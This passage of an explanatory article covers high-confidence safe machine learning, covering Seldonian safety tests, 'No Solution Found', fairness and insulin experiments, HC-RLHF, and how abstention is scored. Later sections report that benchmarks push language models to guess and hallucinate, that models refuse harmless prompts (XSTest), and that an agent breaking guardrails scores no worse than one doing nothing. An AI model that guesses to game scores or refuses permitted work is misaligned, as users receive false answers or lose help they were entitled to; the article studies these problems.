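where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the true distribution is from the closest one that fits the hypothesis. For Model B and a 10% limit, KL is about 0.00237, so no test of power one can average fewer than 1,265 cases. The ideal bet almost achieves this. A fixed test needs about 1,800 cases for a 90% chance of accepting Model B, so a clinic that can stop early may use less data on average. It may also be unlucky, since in about one sample in ten the ideal bet needs more than 2,500.

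Agrawal and colleagues also show that, along certain sequences of shrinking margins, a test of power one needs more data by a factor of about ln ln(1/KL). This extra factor is small and arises because the margin isn't known in advance. Their results assume independent observations from one distribution.

The same reasoning extends from one model to a whole learning algorithm. Suppose the clinic doubles both parts of its data before each try and sets the tolerance to δ/(k(k + 1)) at try k. Under the conditions of a sound consistency proof, the candidate eventually has a fixed positive margin, while the test's allowance shrinks to zero despite the stricter tolerances. The loop therefore returns a model with probability 1, and the probability that this model is unsafe is at most δ. Unlike the failure rate of a consistent algorithm on a single large data set, this probability need not fall to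 zero, because the loop stops as soon as a candidate passes the test, even if an unsafe candidate passes on an early try.

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues suggested that confidence sequences might make feasible a sequential Seldonian algorithm with a total risk of at most δ, even over infinitely many runs. UMass lists the reuse of test data as an open problem and suggests the "reusable holdout", a technique for answering many questions from the same test data.

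Lai reports that the statistician Jerzy Neyman called the theory of power-one tests "a remarkable achievement", but notes that open-ended tests are infeasible in practice because time and money are limited. A clinic with a deadline keeps the safety guarantee, because stopping early only removes chances to make a mistake. However, it is no longer certain to get a model.

### Improving a policy repeatedly

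*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) contains an early loop of this kind. Thomas and colleagues named it Daedalus, after the father in Greek myth who warned Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of policies that have passed a safety test, which at first contains only the existing policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the policy on the list that looks best, and record a fixed number of new episodes.
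2. Add a fifth of the episodes to the training data and the rest to the test data.
3. Use the training data to choose a candidate, and the test data to check that it performs at least as well as a baseline.
4. If it passes and looks better than every policy on the list, add it and empty the test data.

After returning "No Solution Found", Daedalus keeps its test data and adds to it in the next round. The existing policy keeps running in the meantime, so the algorithm has a fallback and a steady supply of records.

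The guarantee is that each round has a probability of at most δ of adding a policy worse than the baseline. For k rounds together, the paper gives a limit of min(1, 2δ), apparently a misprint for min(1, kδ), which appears in the 2019 supplement. At 5% per round, the limit reaches 100% after twenty rounds, so a user who wants protection over the whole sequence has to divide δ among the rounds or use another sequential method.

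For practical use, Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that never discards its test data. Later tests then have more evidence, but the guarantee becomes approximate after the first change of policy. This is because old test data can affect which policy runs next, which affects the training data the algorithm collects and the candidate it chooses. The algorithm then tests that candidate partly on the same old data. The researchers expected the resulting error to be small compared with how conservative their exact bound is.

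Their experiments fit this. Daedalus2 was allowed to accept an unsafe policy up to 5% of the time, but it never accepted one in a small grid world or a marketing task based on real company data. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, it accepted one in under 0.6% of cases.

Working in rounds also made better use of the data. With 200 episodes of Mountain Car and approximate bounds, a single run on one batch produced policies with an average score of about 0.6 out of 1, compared with 0.7 to 0.86 when working in rounds. An improved policy generates records of better behaviour, which tighten the bounds for even better policies in a way that more records from the old policy would not.

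### What to do after NSF

A clinic that receives "No Solution Found" can gather more data, relax its constraint, accept a larger δ or keep its fallback. Keeping the fallback adds no statistical risk because it requires no new test, but patients are only as safe as the fallback is. Gathering more data helps if a shortage of data caused the result. Before the first try, the clinic should decide when it will test again and how it will divide δ among the tries.

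Raising δ saves little data, and raising it after seeing the result is misleading. Suppose a clinic tests a model at δ = 5%, then 10%, then 20% on the same records, stopping when the model passes. A model just over the limit passes in about 20% of samples. The clinic's real tolerance was therefore 20% from the start, even if the model passed at 10% and the clinic reports 10%.

Changing the constraint after seeing the data can fit it to chance patterns in the sample. Suppose Model D misses 12% of urgent cases in each of ten equally common types of complaint. After the algorithm returns NSF on 700 test cases, the clinic excludes the three types with the most misses from the constraint. The observed miss rate among the remaining test cases falls to about 10%, although the true rate is still 12%. Testing on fresh records would reveal this, because the clinic didn't use those records to choose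 which types to exclude.

If the upper bound on a model's miss rate is 14%, the clinic can raise its limit to 14% and accept that same model, because the bound is valid whatever the limit. But if it reruns the algorithm with the new limit, candidate selection may pick a cheaper model, and testing that model on the same records counts as a second try.

A clinic can also plan its concessions in advance. It might decide to test at a 10% limit first, and at 12% if the result is NSF, with half of δ for each test. Both tests can use the same test records if the clinic learns only that the first test returned NSF, because the records then cannot influence what it does next. Researchers at UMass would like algorithms to explain why they returned NSF, for example by estimating how much more data they need. The plan would remain valid if the explanation were based on the training data, but an explanation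 based on the test data could influence the clinic's next choice, which would then need new test records.

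## How often do these methods return a solution in practice?

A consistency theorem describes what happens as the data grow without limit, so the clinic can't use it to determine whether 700 urgent cases are enough. Experiments give a better idea. In a typical one, researchers draw many training sets at each of several sizes from a large data set, run the algorithm on each set, and plot three curves against training set size.

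### Three curves

The first curve shows performance, such as a classifier's accuracy or a policy's average reward. The second shows the return rate, and the third shows the failure rate. For a consistent Seldonian algorithm, the return rate should start near zero and approach 100% as the amount of data grows, and the failure rate should stay at or below δ at every sample size. An algorithm that cannot abstain has a return rate of 100% at every sample size.

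The performance curve depends on which runs the researchers count. For insulin dosing, Thomas and colleagues plot one average over all runs, including those that kept the initial policy, and another over only the runs that changed it. When the method rarely returns a solution, the first average mostly reflects the initial policy, and the second is based on only a few runs.

With real data, nobody knows the true g(θ) of a returned solution. Researchers estimate it from records kept out of training, so the failure rate is also an estimate.

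The number of trials limits how precisely researchers can estimate the return rate. If an algorithm returns a solution in all of 250 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its return rate at that training set size is above 98.8%. But an algorithm whose return rate had levelled off at 99% would also return a solution in all 250 trials about 8% of the time. The curves also stop at the largest training set the researchers tried, so a rising return rate fits consistency but can't prove it.

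Only methods that can abstain from returning a solution have a return rate to plot. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one, so it always has a policy to use.

### Predicting grades under five definitions of fairness

Thomas and colleagues had the entrance exam scores and later grades of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university. Their classifiers predicted whether a student's average grade over the first three semesters would be at least 3.0, where an A counts as 4. The researchers repeated the experiment with five definitions of fairness between men and women.

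| Definition | What it compares between men and women | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to do well | Ratio of at least 80% |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to do well | Gap of 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of strong students predicted to do badly | Gap of 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | Share of weak students predicted to do well | Gap of 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error together | 0.35 |

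The researchers ran 250 trials for each training set size, with δ set to 5%. In each trial, they drew a training set and then a larger set of other students, which they used to check whether the classifier was fair.

The exact version of the algorithm, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, and the approximate version, which uses the t-test, both had failure rates below 5% for every fairness definition and dataset size. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two existing methods designed for fairness, often returned unfair classifiers when given little data, even under the definitions they were designed for. Ordinary classifiers were typically unfair at every dataset size.

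In some cases, the Seldonian algorithms had low return rates and low accuracy. Given enough data, both versions consistently returned fair classifiers that were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

The exact version should need more data, but the difference is probably much smaller than in the résumé example, where it needed 30 times as much. Suppose a classifier predicts that 50% of men and 45% of women will do well, and the limit on the gap is 15 points. If the algorithm bounds the two shares separately, then to have a 50% chance of passing it needs about 1,750 test students with Hoeffding's inequality and about 1,000 with the t-test. Hoeffding's worst-case assumption is nearly true for yes-or-no predictions when about half are yes. It is far too pessimistic for errors in predicted aptitude, which usually lie close together despite their wide possible range.

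Thomas and colleagues also used the approximate Seldonian regression algorithm to predict the grades. Ordinary linear regression was biased against women, with a gap of 0.28 grade points between its average errors for men and women. The Seldonian algorithm reduced the gap to 0.03, within the limit of 0.05, and returned a solution in all 43,303 trials.

That return rate is weak evidence of how often the algorithm would return a solution at another university. Each trial left out one student and trained on all the others, so any two training sets were almost identical. The result does show that this data set was large enough.

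### Insulin dosing

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials on a detailed simulator of human metabolism. In these trials, a policy was a formula for how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Since the fallback was the initial policy, the return rate was the share of trials in which the algorithm changed that policy.

The algorithm improved the policy with one to five months of data, which is only about 30 to 150 records at one per day. It did not choose a policy that increased the prevalence of low blood sugar in any of the 200 independent trials, so we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1.5%.

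For comparison, the researchers ran a similar algorithm without the safety constraint. Its reward penalised low blood sugar, yet it often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common. Some of these policies also scored lower on that reward than the initial policy. The penalty was part of the algorithm's objective, but it didn't prevent the algorithm from returning a policy based on too little evidence.

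The Seldonian algorithm could manage with so few records partly because it used approximate bounds. It also avoided the product of probabilities that makes importance sampling so unstable over many decisions. Instead of learning a single formula, it learned a probability distribution from which to draw formulas. Each record then needs only one weight:

(probability of drawing that formula under the new distribution) / (probability under the old one)

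The weight therefore no longer grows with the number of decisions in a day.

Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and do not recommend using the learned policies on patients. A real person's metabolism may change over five months, which would make the early records less useful.

### Why "use enough data" is not a rule

In a 2019 NeurIPS paper, Metevier and colleagues compared RobinHood, with δ set to 5%, to several other algorithms, including a baseline without a safety test. Such a baseline might appeal to a user who hopes that plenty of data will make a safety test unnecessary.

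RobinHood produced fair policies in all three applications it was tested on, and they performed about as well as its competitors' policies. For a tutoring system, the researchers collected data in a user study and wrote their own definitions of fairness. For loans, they used a data set of German credit applicants, and for criminal recidivism, they used records released by the news organisation ProPublica.

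For loans and recidivism, the safety test used only 24% of the data. The researchers kept 60% for evaluation and gave RobinHood the other 40%, of which it used 60% for the test. The German data set has 1,000 applicants, so the test used 240 of them. For tutoring, RobinHood received 80% of the data and used bootstrap bounds, which make the guarantee approximate.

A baseline without a safety test always returns a policy. If it searches for policies that appear fair in the training data, its failure rate should fall as the data grow, and with enough data it may be as safe as RobinHood. But how much data is enough depends on facts about the problem that the user doesn't know.

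The clinic example shows how much the amount of data needed can vary. Suppose the clinic's algorithm returns the cheapest model with an observed miss rate of 10% or less, and the cheapest model overall is unsafe. The table shows how many urgent cases the clinic needs before the algorithm returns that unsafe model in fewer than 5% of samples.

| True miss rate of the cheapest model | Urgent cases needed |
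|---|---|
| 12% (Model D) | about 750 |
| 10.5% | about 10,000 |
| 10.1% | about 250,000 |

A clinic with 10,000 cases would be safe from Model D. But if the cheapest model missed 10.1% of urgent cases, the algorithm would still return it in more than a third of samples. The clinic can't tell which row of the table applies, because that depends on the true miss rate it is trying to find out. A safety test doesn't reduce how much data the clinic needs, but when there is too little, the algorithm usually returns NSF instead of an unsafe model.

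### When predictions have little effect

Weber and colleagues tested THEIA on the foster care problem and on a loan problem, in which a classifier predicted which of 250,000 clients would fall seriously behind on payments. The loan constraint had the same form as the foster care constraint but protected two age groups instead of two racial groups. In both problems, δ was 10% for each group.

In 500 trials on the foster care data, THEIA began to return models when it had 3.1% of the available data, though a footnote gives about 1.5%. With 12.5% of the data, it returned a model 90% of the time. On the loan data, it needed only about 0.1%, or some 250 clients. None of the returned models violated either constraint. With little data, its foster care models were about 90% accurate, slightly less than those of other methods, but this difference disappeared as the amount of data increased.

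These foster care figures come from an experiment in which predictions had a strong effect. The young people's characteristics were real, but a formula generated their outcomes:

outcome = −(α × prediction + (1 − α) × random number)

The prediction is 1 for "will find a job" and 0 otherwise, and lower outcomes are better. The random number has a different distribution for each racial group. As before, α sets how strongly the outcome depends on the prediction, and the main experiment used α = 0.9.

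A smaller α reduces a better model's margin and makes outcomes noisier. If a new model predicts a job for a larger share of a group, by ten percentage points, lowering α from 0.9 to 0.1 cuts its margin from 0.09 to 0.01. In the noisier group, the standard deviation of individual outcomes also rises from about 0.46 to about 0.90. The number of records needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to margin, so it increases about 300-fold. This estimate assumes that the model predicts a job for half the group, and it ignores the extra noise from importance weights.

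This fits the fall in THEIA's return rate as α approached zero. A figure such as 12.5% of the data is therefore not much use for estimating how much data another problem needs, since predictions may matter much less there.

Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and ordinary logistic regression always returned a model, but never one that satisfied both constraints. An earlier Seldonian algorithm often returned models with less data than THEIA, but these failed too. The methods designed for fairness enforced standard definitions of it, such as equal error rates, while Weber and colleagues judged them by limits on later outcomes, so the failures show that a safety test on the wrong constraint gives no protection. THEIA had no direct competitor, because no existing method could enforce those limits from past data alone.

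In the loan experiment, the effect of decisions on clients changed after the data were collected. THEIA's guarantee doesn't cover such changes, but its models still satisfied the constraints. A larger change, or one in another direction, could have made the models unsafe.

### Training language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the same two steps to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, learns one score for helpfulness and another, called the cost, for harm. It first trains the model to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a limit τ. The safety test then applies the t-test to data from separate prompts.

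Language models have far too many weights for a black-box search like RobinHood's, so HC-RLHF adjusts all the weights gradually, as ordinary training does.

The researchers measured the failure rate with a model of 1.5 billion weights. They set δ at 10% and τ at 0, and ran 30 trials on resampled training sets of 1,000 examples. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the return rate was 100%. None was unsafe, so the failure rate was zero.

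Thirty independent trials without a failure would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. Resampled training sets are not fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The experiment also provides little evidence about the safety test itself, because there were no unsafe candidates for it to reject. The researchers proved the safety guarantee but did not prove consistency, and because they used only one training set size, they could not show how the return rate changes with more data.

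A second experiment used a model of 3 billion weights, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. The researchers tried five limits on the average cost, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at every limit, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, failed at the two strictest. The researchers ran only one trial at each limit, which they acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate.

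HC-RLHF's extra caution did not make its answers less helpful. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. On harmlessness, HC-RLHF won 46% of comparisons and lost 29%.

"Safe" here means that the average cost is low enough, so the guarantee is only as good as the cost score. The score comes from pairs of answers in which people marked the more harmful one. If C is the cost, the training assumes that

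Pr(people judge answer 1 more harmful than answer 2) = σ(C(answer 1) − C(answer 2))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the costs matters. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but a model with an average cost of −3 would then have an average of +2 and fail the test at τ = 0. Safe RLHF uses additional training terms to push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these out. The return rate therefore depends on a zero point that the human judgements don't determine. To choose a meaningful limit, a user would have to look at answers with various costs and decide which are acceptable.

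### Cooperating with unfamiliar teammates

Most of this evidence comes from the group that designed the methods. Philip Thomas is an author of all four papers: the one on grades and insulin, and those on RobinHood, THEIA and HC-RLHF. The researchers also chose the limits, and a looser limit raises the return rate by giving good solutions a larger margin. But the code for the grade and insulin experiments and for HC-RLHF is public, so others can repeat them.

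*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach, using a new algorithm, to agents that have to cooperate with teammates they have never met, such as warehouse robots from different manufacturers. The algorithm takes a short list of policies and a record of past episodes. It tests every policy on the list, dividing δ among them, and returns the passing policy with the highest estimated reward.

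To evaluate a policy, the algorithm first uses part of the data to build a model of the game and of how the teammates behave. This model predicts how well the policy would do, and importance weights then correct the prediction's errors. This "doubly robust" estimate is correct on average even if the model is wrong, as long as the algorithm knows the policy that generated the data. If the model is fairly good, the corrections are small, so the estimate varies much less than one based on importance weights alone.

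Zorzi and colleagues tested the algorithm in three games. In Chain World and a two-player version of Blackjack, the constraint required enough agreement between the players' actions. In a foraging game, where players collect food together, the constraint required a minimum reward. The baseline returned the policy with the highest estimated reward.

| Game | δ | Return rate of the new algorithm | Failure rate of the baseline |
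|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World | 15% | About 25% with 20 episodes | 10% to 25%, depending on the amount of data |
| Blackjack | 5% | Starts to return policies at about 5,000 episodes | Often fails |
| Foraging | 5% | About 75% with 10,000 episodes | Zero from 5,000 episodes |

The table's return rates for Chain World and foraging are for the t-test. An exact bound made the algorithm more cautious in Blackjack and slightly more cautious in foraging.

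The baseline became safe in the foraging game because the constraint was on the reward. Once it could estimate rewards accurately, the policy it ranked highest was also safe. In the other two games, a policy could earn a high reward with too little agreement, so better reward estimates did not make the baseline safe.

The new algorithm returned no unsafe policies in Chain World or foraging. In Blackjack with very little data, the version with the t-test occasionally returned one. This happened in a small share of all runs, but hardly any runs with so little data returned a policy, so unsafe policies may have been a large share of those returned.

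Zorzi and colleagues set each limit by hand so that some policies on the list would satisfy it. In Blackjack, exactly one of the four policies did. The return rates therefore come from problems that were known to have a solution, while the clinic doesn't know whether its problem has one.

They also ran the same safety test with an older estimate that relies on importance weights alone. In Chain World, it never returned an unsafe policy, but it rarely returned any policy. In Blackjack, its failure rate was zero because it never returned a policy, even with 10,000 episodes.

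## How should abstention be scored so that a useless system does not look safe?

A return rate of zero shows that an algorithm never returns a solution. But if an algorithm returns a system that can decline individual questions, that system can be just as useless, because it may decline them all.

An algorithm that returns No Solution Found (NSF) abstains once, and the clinic gets no model. A model already in use can instead abstain on single cases, sorting some patients itself and passing the others to a nurse.

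The return rate does not show whether a model simply refers every patient to a nurse. Suppose the clinic counts a miss only when the model itself assigns an urgent patient to wait. A model that refers everyone then has a miss rate of zero and a margin of ten percentage points, the largest possible. With 150 urgent test cases, it passes the safety test every time, even under Hoeffding's bound. An algorithm that returns this model whenever it passes is Seldonian and consistent, even though nurses still have to sort every patient.

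### Coverage and error

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system with two numbers. Let s(x) be 1 if the system answers case x and 0 if it abstains. Then

coverage = E[s(x)]

error = E[loss × s(x)] / coverage

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and the error is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that sorts 60 of 100 patients and gets 3 wrong has a coverage of 60% and an error of 5%. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a system can trivially avoid all errors by rejecting every case, so they ask how much coverage is possible at a given level of error.

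They focus mainly on systems that must never be wrong. Like Rivest and Sloan, they assume that the labels are error-free and that one of the candidate rules is correct, and their system answers only when all the rules that fit the training cases agree. No strategy that never errs can have higher coverage, because if two remaining rules disagree about a case, either could be correct, so any answer might be wrong.

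For a list of N rules and m training cases, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The derivation starts with any group of rules that all agree on at most a share 1 − ε of cases. The group survives training only if its members agree on every training case, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). There are at most 2^N such groups, so the probability that any of them survives is at most 2^N × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

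With 100 rules and δ at 5%, coverage is at least 93% after 1,000 cases and 99.3% after 10,000. It approaches 1 without a single error, which is the counterpart of consistency for single questions. But avoiding every error takes much more data than allowing a few. A learner that answers every question using any rule that fits the same 1,000 cases would have an error rate below 0.8%, with the same confidence. The data it needs grows with the logarithm of N, while the data needed for perfect answers grows with N itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, in the worst case, no strategy for perfect answers can reduce that requirement by more than a constant factor.

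With infinitely many rules, coverage can stay at zero. Suppose the clinic takes two measurements of each patient, and some straight line separates urgent patients from the rest. On a chart, the two groups lie on arcs that bulge towards each other. A new urgent patient almost always lies just outside the polygon formed by the earlier urgent patients, because the arc bulges out between its corners. Some lines that fit all the earlier patients put the new one on the urgent side and others do not, so the system abstains. This happens with every new patient, however many the clinic has seen.

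A learner that answered every case would do well here, since any line that fits enough earlier patients has an error rate close to zero. The system is useless because it is required to make no errors at all. Coverage can approach 1 again under further assumptions, such as that the measurements come from a finite mixture of normal distributions.

Some of the clinic's labels are wrong, so any system that sorts its patients has to risk some mistakes. The clinic must then decide how many correct answers make up for one mistake.

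### What an error should cost

Suppose three systems take the same test of 100 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 25 wrong. The second answers none. The third answers 60 and gets 3 wrong.

| | Always answers | Never answers | Answers 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / skipped | 75 / 25 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 57 / 3 / 40 |
| Number of errors | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 75% | 0% | 57% |
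| Score if an error costs 1 point | 50 | 0 | 54 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points | −150 | 0 | 30 |

The system that never answers makes the fewest errors, and the one that always answers has the highest accuracy. The third system scores best when the penalty per error is between about 0.8 and 19 points. Above 19 points, never answering scores best, which is reasonable because the penalty for the third system's 3 mistakes then outweighs the credit for its 57 correct answers.

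A system can use the price to decide when to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs t points and abstaining earns 0. If the system has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)t

This is above zero when

p > t / (1 + t)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, any guess is worthwhile when errors carry no penalty. With a 1-point penalty for errors, the system should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. This threshold rises to 75% with a 3-point penalty and 90% with a 9-point penalty.

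Suppose the first and third systems in the example have the same knowledge. The first then correctly answers 57 of the 60 questions that the third answered, and 18 of the 40 (45%) that the third skipped. Guessing on those 40 raises the score only if t/(1 + t) is below 45%, which means the penalty t for a wrong answer must be below about 0.8 points.

The rule only helps a system whose confidence is accurate. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a system that is right 60% of the time when it is 90% confident loses an average of 0.6 points on each such answer.

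Scoring an abstention as zero is also a choice. At the clinic, every patient the model passes on takes up a nurse's time. If abstaining costs c points, answering pays when

p > (t − c) / (1 + t)

With t at 9 and c at half a point, the threshold falls from 90% to 85%. The system that never answers now scores −50 instead of 0. The clinic can set c according to what happens to patients when the model abstains, just as the safety of NSF depends on the fallback.

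### Why language models guess

Most tests of language models do not deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models keep producing "hallucinations", or plausible falsehoods. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" earns nothing and a guess might earn a point, so abstaining is never the best choice. A model that always guesses gets a higher score than one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty.

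Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still get a lower grade than a fair answer containing a falsehood. Developers who optimise their models for such scores therefore have a reason to make them guess. The paper does not test this argument about incentives by training a model under different scoring rules.

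They also reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a fixed database of questions and a calculator could answer the stored questions, do arithmetic, and otherwise output "I don't know". It would not hallucinate, but it could answer very few of the questions people actually ask.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They would instead add an instruction to the existing benchmarks, telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold. For a threshold q, the matching penalty is q/(1 − q), which is the earlier formula solved for t. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

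They want the instructions to state the threshold so that a single model can do well at every threshold by changing when it answers. If the threshold isn't stated, a model suited to a small penalty will guess too often when the penalty is large. Testers could also check whether the model follows the instruction by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

### How often current models guess

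The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same objection to leaving wrong guesses unpenalized when it launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. It acknowledged that in other work, such as coding new features, attempts that might fail are still useful. A programmer can often test the code and discard it if it fails, so an error does little harm.

The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error costs one point. Only three models scored above zero at the launch. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the benchmark, reports that the two most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, each got 39% of the questions right. Of the questions they did not get right, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and GPT-5 81%. The firm calls this share the hallucination rate:

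wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

In the example, the rate is 100% for the system that always answers, 0% for the one that never answers, and 7% (3 out of 43) for the third. A low rate can therefore come from good judgement or from hardly answering at all. In early September 2026, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. It was not among the top three on the main score, so it got at most about 44% of the questions right, and probably far fewer given its size.

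The firm has since replaced many of the questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard at the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Carbon the best main score. For two of these models, the published figures are enough to work out the rest, within rounding error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Skipped or partly right | Hallucination rate | Main score |
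|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for an error were less than about half a point, and lower if the penalty were larger. Gemini 4 Argon had a low hallucination rate but was not among the top three on the main score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

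Whether a lower rate is an improvement depends on accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older questions, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra was therefore better at recognising what it did not know, and had not simply answered less.

Other tests use the term "hallucination rate" for very different measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours. Neither number is comparable with the 51% that Artificial Analysis found for the same model.

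The firm's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives abstention some credit. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 10 of the index's 100 points depend on accuracy in AA-Omniscience and 5 on the hallucination rate. A model that never answers gets no accuracy points but all 5 hallucination points, a third of the 15 available. This useless system would still come last, behind the system that always answers, with 7.5 points, and the one that answers 60 questions, with 10.4. Nearly all the other tests in the index require the model to complete a task or give a correct answer, so abstaining throughout would earn little more than those 5 points.

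The combined score can fall when a model answers a question correctly instead of abstaining. The correct answer raises the model's hallucination rate, because the same number of wrong answers is now a larger share of the questions it did not get right. A model with 70 right answers, 25 wrong and 5 skipped would get 7.83 points. If it answered one of the skipped questions correctly, its score would fall to 7.79. The main AA-Omniscience score avoids this, since a correct answer always raises it.

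### Needless refusals

A language model may also decline a question it could answer well, because the question looks dangerous. XSTest, a set of prompts that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, measures this. It contains 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse. A model that refuses everything handles all 200 unsafe prompts correctly and fails on all 250 safe ones, so testers need to report the two results separately.

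For AI agents, a single score can combine safety and usefulness. In its version of AutomationBench, a test of office work in simulated apps, Artificial Analysis gives each task objectives to achieve and guardrails not to break. An agent that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it achieved. An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails, but it also gets zero because it achieves no objectives.

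Scoring both abstentions and violations at zero prevents a useless agent from looking good, but it means a violation scores no worse than abstaining. An agent with a 30% chance of breaking a guardrail still gets a higher average score by attempting the task than by abstaining. If the testers wanted the agent to abstain in such cases, they would have to score violations below zero.

### Filtering out doubtful claims

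A long answer can be partly right, so a system can also abstain on single claims within it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that splits a model's answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. The aim is a probability of at least 1 − α that all the remaining claims are true.

Suppose α is 10% and people have checked the claims in 99 earlier answers. For each answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. It then uses the 90th lowest of these 99 thresholds. If a new question comes from the same source as the earlier ones, the threshold needed to remove every false claim from its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the one in use. A threshold higher than necessary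 doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only deletes more claims.

An answer with no claims left contains nothing false, so it counts as correct. Like NSF, the empty answer lets the method always keep its guarantee. But suppose the model gave its maximum confidence to a false claim in 15 of the 99 earlier answers. Only an empty answer would be correct in those 15 cases, so the 90th threshold would be above the maximum. The method would then delete every claim from every new answer, and all of its answers would count as correct.

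Users therefore need to know how much of each answer the filter keeps. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, the method kept most of the original output while guaranteeing correctness with 80% to 90% probability. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) lets the level of the guarantee vary between questions. When a strict guarantee would require deleting too much of an answer, its method keeps more and reports a lower probability that everything kept is true.
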